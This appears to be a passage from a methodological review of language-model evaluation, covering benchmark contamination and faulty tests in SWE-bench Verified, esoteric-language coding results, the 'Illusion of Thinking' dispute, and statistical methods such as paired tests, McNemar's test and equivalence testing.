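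In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), McCoy and colleagues report that OpenAI's o1 did much better than earlier models, especially on rare versions of common tasks, such as forming an acronym from the second letter of each word. But its accuracy on shift ciphers still ranged from 92% for the most likely answers to 47% for the least likely. It also tended to write less reasoning when the answer was likely, so the amount of reasoning can differ even where accuracy is the same.

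Later models have handled some rare tasks almost perfectly. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so with swapped operators in short programs, and GPT-5.4 did so with the scrambled alphabet. Those tests did not vary how likely the answers were, so answer likelihood may still affect accuracy even if task rarity now matters less.

### One benchmark with both kinds of error

SWE-bench Verified shows why removing one source of error is not enough. This set of 500 programming problems has both leaked solutions and faulty tests. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026, when the best score had risen slowly from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

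Among the 138 problems that OpenAI audited, 35.5% had tests that accepted only one way of writing the solution. Another 18.8% had tests for things the description never mentioned. In one case, the original programmers had fixed three bugs in a mathematical function at once. The description covers only one of them, but the tests check all three, so models often made the requested fix and still failed.

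To check whether other models had seen the problems before, OpenAI had GPT-5 question them for up to 15 turns about each problem, trying to draw out details they had not been given. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, quoted a comment from the original code word for word. This kind of probe can show that a model has seen the exact problem, which a lower score on new questions cannot, but it does not measure how much memory raised the model's score. A better clue to the size of that effect is that GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone.

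A rough calculation shows how the errors combine. Let f be the share of problems with unfair tests, s the share of problems that a model can really solve, and r the share of the remaining fair problems that it passes from memory. If it passes a share m of the unfair ones because it remembers what the tests require, then

score = (1 − f)[s + (1 − s)r] + fm.

The audit found about 82 unfair problems, so f is at least 82/500, or 0.164. If GPT-5.2's 31 surprising successes were all among them, m is 31/82, or 0.38. The two models below are invented.

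| | Real skill (s) | Fair problems rescued by memory (r) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | None | 81% |
| Model B | 70% | Two-thirds | 81% |

Models A and B have identical scores, but the benchmark underestimates A by 9 points and overestimates B by 11. Repairing the tests would raise both scores without removing B's advantage from remembering the problems. Replacing the problems with new ones would remove that advantage, but A could still lose points to unfair tests.

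OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. The same kind of questioning found fewer and milder signs of memorization there, and no model could reproduce a complete solution. Fair tests may be harder to guarantee. SWE-bench Verified was meant to fix an earlier benchmark, and three experts had reviewed every problem in it, but a later audit with at least six engineers per problem found the faults described above.

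## Unfamiliar programming languages, tools and answer limits

Most new programming problems still ask for a solution in Python, which is abundant in models' training data. Researchers can instead keep the problem and require an unfamiliar language. They often use *esoteric languages*, which programmers invented as jokes or challenges and hardly anyone uses for real work. These languages are also awkward by design, so a low score may have little to do with their rarity.

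### A language with eight commands

Urban Müller created Brainfuck in 1993. Its memory is a long row of cells, each holding a number from 0 to 255 and starting at zero. A program works on one cell at a time.

| Commands | Effect |
|---|---|
| `>` and `<` | Move one cell to the right or left |
| `+` and `-` | Add 1 to the current cell or subtract 1 from it |
| `,` and `.` | Read one typed character into the cell, or print the cell as a character |
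| `[` and `]` | Repeat the commands between them until the current cell is zero |

The program `,+.` reads a character, adds 1 to its numeric code and prints the character with the new code. If the user types 5, it prints 6, but if the user types 9, it prints a colon, because the colon's code comes right after the code for the character 9.

Adding two digits takes a loop, as in `,>,[<+>-]<.`, which reads two characters and adds the second to the first one unit at a time. If the user types 12, the cells contain 49 and 50, the codes for "1" and "2". Their sum is 99, the code for "c", so the program prints "c" instead of 3. Subtracting 48 before printing fixes this only for sums up to 9. A general program also has to handle negative numbers, longer numbers and carrying. In Python, `print(sum(map(int, input().split())))` does all of this in one line.

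### Scores in five rare languages

*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) contains 80 short problems, ranging from printing a greeting to converting Roman numerals. Models had to solve each one in five languages: Brainfuck, Befunge-98 (which arranges its commands on a grid), Whitespace (which uses only spaces, tabs and line breaks), Unlambda (which has functions but no variables) and Shakespeare (whose programs read like plays). A solution counted only if it passed all six tests for the problem.

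The models were GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting, o4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3-235B and Kimi K2.5. Every prompt included notes on the language. One method added nothing else, and another added three solved examples. A third ran the program, showed the model the results and let it revise the program up to five times. The last two methods also gave feedback, and added model calls to criticise or plan the program. The table gives the best score by any model with any method.

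| Language | Repositories tagged on GitHub | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 684,596 | 100% |
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 6.2% |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0% |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 11.2% |
| Unlambda | 25 | 1.2% |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5% |

In rare languages, models solved problems only from the easiest quarter of the set and scored zero on the other 60 problems (a floor effect).

It is unclear which models produced these scores. The March 2026 version of the paper lists GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2. The May version lists GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.5 in their place, with the same 75 scores. Many of these are zeros, but three new models are unlikely to reproduce all the nonzero scores too. The versions also differ on whether the first prompt included the test cases.

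The benchmark's project page, *EsoLang-Bench*, presents the gap as evidence that models write code from memorised training data instead of reasoning about it. In the May version, Sharma and Chopra report that solved examples added only 0.8 points on average. Even with eight attempts at each problem, no model solved anything in three of the languages. They took this as evidence of "a real capability ceiling".

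The result from giving models solved examples is hard to trust. According to the paper's appendix, the three Brainfuck examples were problems from the test, so a model could have scored 3.8% by copying them. But GPT-5.4 scored 2.5% and Kimi K2.5 scored zero. Either the appendix lists the wrong examples or the models failed to copy answers they had been given.

The zero scores on Whitespace may partly reflect the answer format. Sharma and Chopra confirmed that tokenizers can reproduce a Whitespace program exactly. But the models put visible text in their answers, such as an English introduction, even when instructed not to. The spaces in an English sentence count as commands in Whitespace, so an introduction can break a correct program. The sample answer in the paper also had visible characters in the program itself, so removing the introduction might not have fixed it.

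### The same problems with tools

In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (June 2026), Sharma, Thorat and Chopra gave the same problems to coding *agents*, which are models connected to software that lets them edit files and run commands over many turns. The researchers left out Unlambda because its interpreter, the program that runs Unlambda code, was too slow.

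| Agent's model | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, highest reasoning setting | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.8% | 99.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 87.5% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 86.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 70.0% | 80.0% | 15.0% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 88.8% | 21.3% | 13.8% | 6.3% | 32.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.3% | 7.5% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 24.7% |
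| Kimi K2.5 | 31.3% | 2.5% | 6.3% | 5.0% | 11.3% |

GPT-5.4 failed one of 320 problems. The results of two repeat sessions for each agent and language never differed by more than two problems.

On Brainfuck and Befunge-98, the best agents mostly wrote *generators*, which are programs in a familiar language that write programs in the unfamiliar one. The researchers call this metaprogramming, and the prompt did not suggest it. A Python generator can name memory cells and track their positions. If the program is at cell 3 and the cell named "carry" is cell 7, the generator writes `>>>>`. A person or model writing Brainfuck directly has to count those steps every time, and one miscount can break the rest of the program.

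On the fourth Brainfuck problem, which asks for the sum of two integers, Opus 4.6 switched from writing Brainfuck by hand to writing a program that generates it. Its 1,884-character handwritten program had failed the tests, but the generator produced a 24,500-character program that passed. Opus 4.6 reused the generator's parts in later problems.

### From 5 problems to 79

Here are the Brainfuck results for GPT-5.4, assuming that the May version names the right model.

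| Condition | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| No tools, up to five rounds of feedback | 5 of 80 (6.2%) |
| Agent that had to write Brainfuck directly | 29 of 80 (36%) |
| Agent that could write generators | 79 of 80 (99%) |

The first condition differed from the other two in many ways besides the use of an agent. The right-hand column below describes the agent that could write generators.

| | Feedback without tools | Agent |
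|---|---|---|
| Attempts on the official tests | A first program and up to five revisions | Up to three submissions |
| Information after a failed attempt | Each test's input, expected output and actual output | Which or how many tests passed |
| Trial runs on its own inputs | None | Unlimited |
| Output limit | 32,000 tokens per answer | 32,000 tokens per turn, over many turns |
| Work kept for later problems | None | All files from the session |
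| Language notes | Commands, sample programs and common errors | Also reusable patterns and a warning about numbers stored as characters |
| Instructions | Output only the program | Test thoroughly and use every submission |
| Randomness setting (temperature) | 0.2 | The software's default |
| Limit on running a program | 10 seconds | 10 million steps |

The agent had half as many official attempts and learned less from each, so a more lenient test cannot explain its higher score. Unlimited trial runs probably helped a lot, and the warning about numbers, which describes the mistake that makes `,>,[<+>-]<.` print "c", may have too. The output limit may also have hurt the model without tools. If its hidden reasoning counted towards the 32,000 tokens, as is usual, it had to fit both that reasoning and a very long program within the limit. Sharma and colleagues varied the number of trial runs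 alone, but only for Claude models, so we can't say how much each feature contributed to GPT-5.4's rise from 5 problems to 29.

The rise from 29 to 79 is easier to interpret because the model, software and problems were the same. Sharma and colleagues write that they changed nothing else, but according to their appendix, they also took away the agent's shell, the tool for running commands, to stop it from running a generator. Agents normally used the shell to test their Brainfuck programs too, and the paper doesn't explain how they tested without it. The 29 may therefore understate how well GPT-5.4 could do if it wrote Brainfuck directly and could test freely. An agent that could run only the Brainfuck interpreter would be a better control.

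Still, generators very likely account for much of the difference. Opus 4.6 solved 64 problems with them and 27 without. The generator's language made little difference for GPT-5.4, which solved 79 problems with Python, 77 with JavaScript and 79 with Rust.

The hidden tests came from the benchmark's public dataset, so an agent could have looked for them. The researchers told agents not to read the test files and isolated the agents' working folders. They also published parts of GPT-5.4's generators, which do arithmetic rather than print stored answers.

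Agents had already tried these problems in March, with much worse results. On Brainfuck, OpenAI's Codex solved 11 of 80 (13.8%) and Anthropic's Claude Code, running Opus 4.5, solved 10. Sharma and Chopra observed that Codex could handle text but failed whenever it had to read and print ordinary numbers. They concluded that retrying could not create a technique missing from a model's training data, but three months later Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 built that technique themselves.

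The March agents could run their programs, so access to an interpreter does not explain the improvement. They used older models. The paper gives a limit of five attempts per problem, although its log lists ten for some failures, and it doesn't report whether the agents could write generators or tried to. Any of these differences could have contributed to the improvement, but the conclusion about the limits of retrying was wrong.

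### Rare or just difficult

The best models solved every problem in Python, so the problems themselves were not too hard. That doesn't show that rarity caused the failures in the other languages, because moving to a language like Brainfuck also changes how much work each problem takes. A solution in Brainfuck can be hundreds of times longer than one in Python. Making Python count positions from 1, or making "+" subtract, makes the language less familiar but leaves a program about as long as before.

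Sharma and Chopra argue that the languages' rarity explains the low scores. They reason that difficulty alone should not push scores into single digits, since AI systems have won medals at mathematical olympiads and found new algorithms. This argument is weak because finding a clever proof is a different kind of difficulty from writing thousands of symbols without an error. They also cite the models' good results in less common mainstream languages such as Rust, but Rust has variables and functions, so it doesn't require the same bookkeeping as the rare languages.

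Among these five languages, the amount of work a problem takes seems to matter more than the language's rarity. Brainfuck is by far the most common of the five, yet five of the six agents in June had their lowest score on it, or tied for their lowest. Haiku 4.5 solved 65 of 80 problems in Whitespace and only 4 in Brainfuck, although GitHub has 16 times as many repositories for Brainfuck. Brainfuck takes more work because it lacks Whitespace's built-in commands for multiplying, dividing and printing numbers.

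The success of generators also fits this explanation, because a generator does the counting for the model without giving it any more experience with Brainfuck.

Rarity may still matter in comparisons with Python. *In-Context Learning for Esoteric Programming Languages* (2025) covers other rare languages, including Pyth, a very terse language based on Python. Adding human-checked solutions to the prompt raised accuracy on Pyth from 16.7% to 30.8%. Examples can make up for a model's lack of exposure to a language, though they may also supply parts of the solution.

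A direct test would use two invented languages, one with ordinary variables and functions under unfamiliar names and one that works like Brainfuck. If models did well in the first and badly in the second, rarity could not be the main problem. Sharma and Chopra suggest a similar experiment in which researchers would also control how much of the invented language a model had seen in training.

Neither study includes a human score, so comparisons with people offer little guidance here. One of the researchers wrote solutions to most of the problems using only the language notes and an interpreter, which shows that people can learn enough from the notes. But unlike a model that received only the notes, the researcher could test each program before calling it finished.

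### Whether a generator shows the ability

One can object that GPT-5.4 avoided the test. The benchmark was supposed to show whether a model could solve problems in an unfamiliar language, but the generator let GPT-5.4 do most of the reasoning in Python. It had to understand Brainfuck's eight commands well enough to build basic operations, such as copying a cell, but could mostly ignore them after that. Without generators, it solved 50 fewer problems. Its score of 79 with generators is of little use to someone who needs a model to read or repair existing Brainfuck code.

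But the problems asked for a working program, and GPT-5.4 built its own tool to turn Python into Brainfuck. To do this, it had to understand exactly what each Brainfuck command does, and it then found and fixed its own mistakes. Human programmers also rarely write the instructions that a processor carries out, and nobody takes their use of a compiler as a sign that they can't program.

The weaker agents show that building the tool took skill. Sharma and colleagues gave these agents written advice to use generators, and later added a library of working parts.

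| Brainfuck problems solved, of 80 | No help | Advice | Advice and library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12 | 12 | 64 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5 | 8 | 53 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 7 |

Advice alone hardly helped, so these agents didn't fail simply because they hadn't thought of the idea. The library raised the scores of Sonnet and GPT-5.4 mini much more, but Haiku could hardly use it. The library also contained ready-made code for decimal arithmetic and printing numbers, which is the hardest part of many of the problems. The higher scores therefore show that Sonnet and GPT-5.4 mini could combine working parts, but don't show whether they could have written those parts themselves.

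Raising the number of trial runs per problem from three to unlimited had a similarly uneven effect. Opus 4.6 improved on both Brainfuck and Befunge-98, but Haiku stayed near zero on both.

The figure of 79 is the right one for what GPT-5.4 can do in Brainfuck with ordinary programming tools. The figure of 29 is closer to what it can do when it has to keep track of everything itself, though the missing shell makes this uncertain. Neither figure supports the claim that the model could only repeat code from its training data.

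Sharma and colleagues write on their summary page that agents solved the Whitespace problems without building a generator, so banning generators made little difference. But the paper describes an 84-line generator that an agent built before its first Whitespace problem. If agents relied on generators for Whitespace too, the small effect of the ban needs another explanation.

### "The Illusion of Thinking"

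A well-known dispute in 2025 raised the same question of whether a program that produces the answer is as good as the answer. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested reasoning models, including o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on four puzzles that could be made steadily larger. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The others involved crossing a river, swapping two groups of checkers, and solving a version of Blocksworld. The models had to list every move, and a simulator checked the list.

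Reasoning models did better than ordinary ones on medium-sized puzzles, but beyond a certain size the accuracy of both fell to zero. Near that point the reasoning models also began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of their allowance left. (GPT-4.1 and other OpenAI models behaved similarly on the large grammars in RELIC.) Accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi still fell to zero when the prompt included the solution method. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models were fundamentally limited in their reasoning.

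Alex Lawsen wrote a reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), with Anthropic's Claude Opus, partly as a joke. Lawsen later acknowledged mistakes in it, but its two main objections deserve an answer. One is that the lists of moves become extremely long, because a tower of N disks takes at least 2ᴺ − 1 moves. The table assumes ten tokens per move, and its last column assumes that a model has an independent 99.9% chance of getting each move right.

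| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list | Chance of a perfect list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 0.03% |

Claude and DeepSeek-R1 could write up to 64,000 tokens, so on these assumptions they could not have listed all the moves for 13 disks. But their scores collapsed at around eight to ten disks, where the list would easily fit, so running out of space can't be the whole explanation. Another possible explanation, based on the last column, is that even a very reliable solver will usually make a mistake somewhere in a thousand moves, and one mistake made the whole answer wrong. Models also sometimes cut the list short on purpose and said that it would be too long.

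Lawsen asked models for a short program that would print the moves for a 15-disk Tower of Hanoi, and they did well. This shows that they knew the method, which is in many textbooks, but not that they could carry out all 32,767 moves themselves. Similarly, GPT-5.4's generators don't show that it can keep track of Brainfuck's memory cells unaided.

The other objection is that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution. In this puzzle, pairs made up of an actor and an agent cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there. The puzzle is impossible with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, but Shojaee and colleagues counted the models' answers to such puzzles as failures. This objection is right, but it doesn't apply to the smaller puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed with three pairs, which takes 11 moves, although it could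 solve a 31-move Tower of Hanoi. The number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty because each move in the Tower of Hanoi follows a simple rule, whereas crossing the river requires searching for a solution. Shojaee and colleagues also suspected that larger river-crossing puzzles were rare in the training data.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated both puzzles in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). They let reasoning models solve the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time, so that no single answer had to be long, but the models still ran into trouble at around eight disks. On river-crossing puzzles that had solutions, the models succeeded with more than 100 pairs. These puzzles are simpler than their size suggests, because so many pairs can cross only in a boat that holds at least four people. With such a boat, the solver can repeatedly send two pairs over and have one pair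 bring the boat back.

With enough outside help, even a small model can complete a very long list of moves. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini, which is not a reasoning model, to solve a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi in 1,048,575 moves. Each call to the model chose a single move, the prompt supplied the rule for choosing it, and repeated calls voted on the answer. The surrounding system kept track of the disks and filtered out errors, so the result doesn't show that GPT-4.1-mini could do either alone. Still, it shows that a collapse at ten disks is weak evidence of what a model can achieve when it doesn't have to give the whole solution in one answer.

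## Choosing controls and analysing the difference

When a tester changes the form of a task and a model's score falls, the drop may have several causes at once, and no single control can rule out all of them. The table pairs common explanations for a high or low score with the controls that test them.

| Rival explanation | Control | What the control leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The model remembers the answers | New, private questions of matched difficulty | Practice with similar tasks, and whether the difficulty really matches |
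| The model relies on familiar chunks or other surface cues | Wrong options that contain the same cues as the right ones | Cues that the tester has not thought of |
| The model recognises the problem under its new names | An invented system of rules, and a reading of the model's written reasoning | Recognition that the model does not write down |
| The model misunderstood the new rule | A comprehension check | Whether the model can keep to the rule throughout a long problem |
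| The old meaning interferes | New symbols compared with familiar symbols in swapped roles | Any extra work that the swap creates |
| The new form takes more work | The same two forms given to people or to a conventional program | Difficulties that only language models have |
| These particular names are confusing | Several sets of names, drawn at random | Kinds of names that the tester left out |
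| The tokenizer splits the new text badly | The same text split differently, or new symbols that are single tokens | Whether the new split or symbol is itself unfamiliar |
| The answer format or the scoring program causes errors | A second format, and a second way of scoring the same answers | Demands that both formats share |
| The model favours one answer, such as "yes" | Equal numbers of each answer, or a choice between two items | Other preferences, such as for the item shown first |
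| The model had too little room to work | A higher token limit, more attempts or tools | What the model can do without that help |
| The difference is chance | The same form run twice | Errors that both runs share |

Few studies have the resources to run all of these controls. The most useful are those whose results would differ depending on which explanation is correct, and those that reuse answers the model has already given take the least work. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) changed only the rule for extracting final answers from one model's responses to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Measured accuracy rose from 23.2% to 56.6% on the same responses. A tester who scored the default and remapped versions by different rules could easily mistake such a gap for an effect of the symbols.

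Splitting a task into steps can show where the difficulty lies. In *NOLLI*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) gave models puzzles in English and in Korean, which is written with its letters grouped into syllable blocks. DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 74.3% of the English ciphers but only 5.7% of the Korean ones. The researchers then tested 12 models on 150 exercises in shifting Korean letters, with each exercise given in four forms.

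| What the model had to do | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Shift letters that were already separate | 97.9% |
| Separate the letters, then shift them | 26.7% |
| Shift separate letters, then combine them into blocks | 28.2% |
| Separate, shift and combine | 21.9% |

The models could evidently shift letters, so their trouble came from converting between letters and blocks. Why that is hard for them remains unknown.

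Some designs control for two rival explanations at once. *Investigating the interaction of linguistic and mathematical reasoning in language models* (2025) replaces the meaningful parts of number words with invented words built from short tokens in the model's own vocabulary, and separates them with spaces, so that the model can't use what it learned about the language in training and the tokenizer can't merge two meaningful parts into one token. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) tests for interference by giving small models the same input with a standard and an unusual instruction, and scoring both answers against the standard solution. A high score under the unusual instruction means that the model gave the standard answer instead of following the instruction.

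### Comparing the same items

Suppose a model attempts 200 puzzles in their default form and again with new names.

| | Right with new names | Wrong with new names |
|---|---|---|
| Right in the default form | 120 | 30 |
| Wrong in the default form | 10 | 40 |

Its score falls from 150 to 130, or from 75% to 65%. Only the 40 puzzles whose result changed contribute to the drop. With b = 30 losses, c = 10 gains and N = 200 puzzles,

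drop = (b − c)/N = 10 points, and

standard error = √[b + c − (b − c)²/N]/N = √38/200 ≈ 3.1 points.

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 4 to 16 points. Treating the two scores as coming from unrelated sets of puzzles would give a standard error of 4.6 points and an interval from about 1 to 19. With 100 puzzles in the same proportions, the paired interval would be about 1 to 19 and the unpaired one −3 to 23, so only the paired analysis would detect the drop.

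Pairing helps because some puzzles are hard in either form, and comparing the two forms of each puzzle removes that variation. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, consider two versions of a model that both score about 50% but whose results differ on 10% of the items. Ignoring the pairing would overstate the uncertainty in the difference between their scores by a factor of about 2.2.

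*McNemar's test*, which the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947, asks whether the losses outnumber the gains by more than chance would explain. If the names made no difference, each of the 40 changed results would be equally likely to be a loss or a gain, like the toss of a coin. A split at least as uneven as 30 to 10 would then occur about 0.2% of the time. A common approximation is

(b − c)²/(b + c) = 20²/40 = 10,

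which is well above 3.84, the threshold for significance at the 0.05 level. The test gives evidence that there is a drop, while the interval shows how large it may be. *Position* (2025) warns against intervals based on the bell curve, like the ones above, when there are fewer than a few hundred items. A study with 40 puzzles needs an exact or Bayesian method.

A changed result on a single puzzle is much weaker evidence than a changed total, because models also change their answers between identical runs. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) reports a test in which Claude Opus 5 rejected 9 of 18 flawed items, and 8 of 18 in a repeat run. The totals were nearly the same, but only 11 of the 18 individual verdicts matched. The same variation may explain some of the ordering puzzles that GPT-5-mini solved in only one wording. Because of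 such variation, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a null test, which compares two samples from the same model. The earlier method that it adapts also used *positive controls*, which check that a method can find a difference known to exist.

A paired test is possible only if the tester records which answers belong to the same item. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) kept the results of 5,000 items in each condition but did not link them by item, so it had to compare the averages of three runs. In *SyntaxBench* (2026), the English and random strings were separate samples, so an unpaired test was the right choice.

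Testing many models also makes false positives more likely. If 20 models are all unaffected by a renaming, the chance that at least one shows a "significant" drop at the 0.05 level is about 64%, assuming the tests are independent. Holm's correction reduces this risk by comparing the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 0.05 divided by one less than that number, and so on until a p-value exceeds its threshold.

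### Several sets of names

The interval of 4 to 16 points applies to one set of names. QwQ-32B's accuracy on disguised planning puzzles ranged from 5% to 65% depending on the disguise, so a precise result for one set may be of little use for predicting the result for another.

Suppose that five randomly drawn sets lower a model's score by 2, 6, 10, 14 and 18 points. The average drop is still 10, and the standard deviation is 6.3. The standard error is 6.3/√5 ≈ 2.8 points, and with only five sets the multiplier is 2.78 instead of 1.96. The interval for names of this kind is therefore about 2 to 18 points. Adding more puzzles would narrow it only a little, whereas ten more sets of names would probably cut its width by more than half. (This calculation treats the 200 puzzles as fixed, because all five sets use them.)

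Testers must also avoid counting versions of one puzzle as separate puzzles. If ρ is the correlation between answers to two versions of the same puzzle, then for estimating an average score, m versions are worth about

m/[1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent puzzles. With six versions and ρ = 0.5, this is 1.7, so 1,200 answers to 200 puzzles carry about as much information as 343 independent answers. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends *clustered standard errors*, which adjust for this correlation. Another remedy is to estimate the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling whole questions with all their versions, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* does. It also cites a 2026 finding by Messing that typical evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

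A *mixed-effects model* can handle puzzles and names together. One version is

log[P/(1 − P)] = a + bV + uᵢ + Vwᵣ,

where P is the chance of a right answer and V is 1 for a renamed puzzle and 0 for a default one. The term uᵢ measures how easy puzzle i is, and wᵣ is the extra effect of name set r. The model estimates the average effect of renaming, b, and how much that effect varies between sets. A result such as "renaming hurts on average, but some names do no harm" is then visible instead of being lost in the average.

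*New Report* (US National Institute of Standards and Technology, February 2026) also recommends considering such models. It distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on all similar questions, and the same distinction applies to names. In its analysis, language models averaged about 83% both on questions about tables and on questions about logical fallacies. On the tables, they answered any given question more consistently, but their accuracy varied more from one question to another.

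*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) suggests checking a mixed model against clustered standard errors, because a simple mixed model assumes equal correlation within every group of questions.

### Subtracting the drop found elsewhere

If new names make a puzzle harder for anyone, part of the model's drop is not specific to the model. The usual correction is a *difference in differences*:

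extra drop = (model's default score − model's remapped score) − (people's default score − people's remapped score).

Suppose people fall from 70% to 66% on the same 200 puzzles, with a standard error of 2.5 points for that drop. The model's drop is then larger by 10 − 4 = 6 points. The standard error of this difference combines those of the two drops, √(3.1² + 2.5²) ≈ 4.0, which gives an interval of about −2 to 14 points. The results therefore establish that the model's score drops, but not that it drops more than people's. Testers often overlook this when they find a significant drop in the model and a nonsignificant one in people.

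The subtraction makes sense only if both groups attempt the same items and start from similar scores, so it would not work for the full set of puzzles in *LingOly-TOO*.

A classical planner that solves every renamed problem has a drop of zero, so subtracting its drop from the model's changes nothing and can't show how hard the names are to read. Testing people gives some evidence about that, but strings that confuse a person may not confuse a model. It may be better to give the model a simple task with the same names, such as copying a list or finding which of two facts is in the prompt. If the model can do that reliably, trouble reading the names is less likely to explain its drop in planning performance.

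People and models should also receive comparable instructions, practice and time. Misunderstood instructions have made at least one comparison with human memory doubtful. In the *n-back* task, a participant compares each letter with the one n places earlier. *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?* (2024) finds that a weak model's responses to two-back and three-back instructions did not match those tasks, even with demonstrations. Some researchers had attributed language models' failures on the task to limited memory, but this model had apparently not understood what to do, so its low score was poor evidence about memory.

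Excluding models that can't do a task at all is a partial remedy. *CogBattery* (2026) compares 54 open models with people on 13 psychological tasks, then checks the comparison using only models that reach a minimum level on each task. Several gaps between models and people remained. On the n-back task, models also wrongly reported matches for ordinary letters about 26 percentage points more often than people did. Testing only whether models and people found the same letters confusing would have missed this difference.

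An unfamiliar method is not a reason to dismiss a model's success. *Agentic Large Language Models* uses the primatologist Frans de Waal's word "anthropodenial" for the mistake of overlooking an ability because it is not recognisably human in form.

### Points, shares and odds

Two equal drops in percentage points can be very different on other scales, such as odds. If P is the probability of success, the odds are P/(1 − P), so a score of 95% corresponds to odds of 19 to 1.

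| | From 95% to 85% | From 55% to 45% |
|---|---|---|
| Points lost | 10 | 10 |
| Share of the score lost | 10.5% | 18.2% |
| Odds of success | 19 to 5.7 | 1.2 to 0.8 |
| Factor by which the odds fall | 3.4 | 1.5 |
| Increase in errors | Three times as many | 1.2 times as many |

Both models' scores drop by the same number of points. The weaker model loses a larger share of its score, but the stronger model's odds of answering correctly fall by a much larger factor, so which model is "more sensitive" depends on the measure used.

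A difference in percentage points shows how many extra failures to expect. Odds are often better for comparing models with different starting scores, because the same obstacle can remove few points from a model near 100% and many from one near 50%. No scale is right for every task, so a study should always report the two original scores. A claim that one model is affected more than another is safest when it holds on every reasonable scale, as it would if one fell from 95% to 85% and the other from 95% to 45%.

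On yes-or-no tasks, accuracies of 45% and 55% are both close to guessing. The sensitivity measure d′ is usually more informative than accuracy because it accounts for response bias.

### Scores near zero

A model that solves 4% of the default puzzles can't lose 10 points on the remapped ones. Choi and colleagues excluded three models that averaged under 3%. One of them, EXAONE-3.5, scored 0.5% on the translated puzzles in English and 0.4% in Korean, the smallest gap of all 15 models. If they had kept it, the model with the most equal performance in the two languages would have been one that could solve almost none of the puzzles.

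Floor effects also weaken controls that are meant to raise a score. Suppose a model must read the symbols correctly, with probability t, and then apply the rules correctly, with probability r. If these are independent, its score is t × r. Better tokens might raise t from 80% to 100%.

| Chance of applying the rules correctly | Score before | Score after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 72% | 90% | 18 points |
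| 10% | 8% | 10% | 2 points |

The tokens do the same harm in both rows, but a small study would probably miss the gain of 2 points.

This weakens the token control in *LingOly-TOO*, where the model solved under 10% of the puzzles even in their original spelling. It also weakens the direct-answer part of the control by Thimmaiah and colleagues, where GPT-4o-mini scored under 10%, but not the step-by-step part, where the model could evidently apply the rules.

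It is best to choose the difficulty before running the comparison. Choi and colleagues adjusted their puzzles until a reference model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored about 75%, 50% and 25% on three difficulty levels. Scores in this range can rise or fall, whereas a score near 100% has little room to rise even if a change helps.

### Showing that a change makes no difference

A nonsignificant drop, like those in Li's test of proofs with scrambled names, is not evidence that two forms are equivalent.

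In an *equivalence test*, the tester chooses a margin in advance, such as 5 points, and tries to show that the true difference is smaller. The usual method is two one-sided tests (TOST), one to rule out a drop of 5 points or more and the other to rule out a gain that large. At the 0.05 level, this means checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −5 and 5.

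Imagine that the 200 puzzles had produced 20 losses and 20 gains. The two scores would be identical, but the 90% interval would be

0 ± 1.645 × √40/200, or about −5.2 to 5.2 points.

Even identical scores would not demonstrate equivalence within 5 points. If f is the share of items whose result changes and m is the margin, the number of items needed is about

N = (1.64 + 1.28)² × f/m².

This gives an 80% chance of passing the test if the true difference is zero. With f = 0.2, the tester needs about 685 items for a margin of 5 points and about 4,300 for a margin of 2.

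Singh's formula uses 0.84 where it should apparently use 1.28. With 0.84, the chance of passing is only 60%, so the sample sizes in Singh's tables are too small. The main point still stands. Singh compared two compressed versions of Qwen2.5-7B, which store the model's weights less precisely to save memory, on 1,000 school problems. Their scores differed by only 0.58 points, but 9.1% of results changed from right to wrong and 8.5% from wrong to right. Showing equivalence within 2 points would take 2,730 problems by Singh's formula and about 3,780 by the corrected one. None of the 16 published equivalence claims that Singh examined had a numerical margin set in advance.

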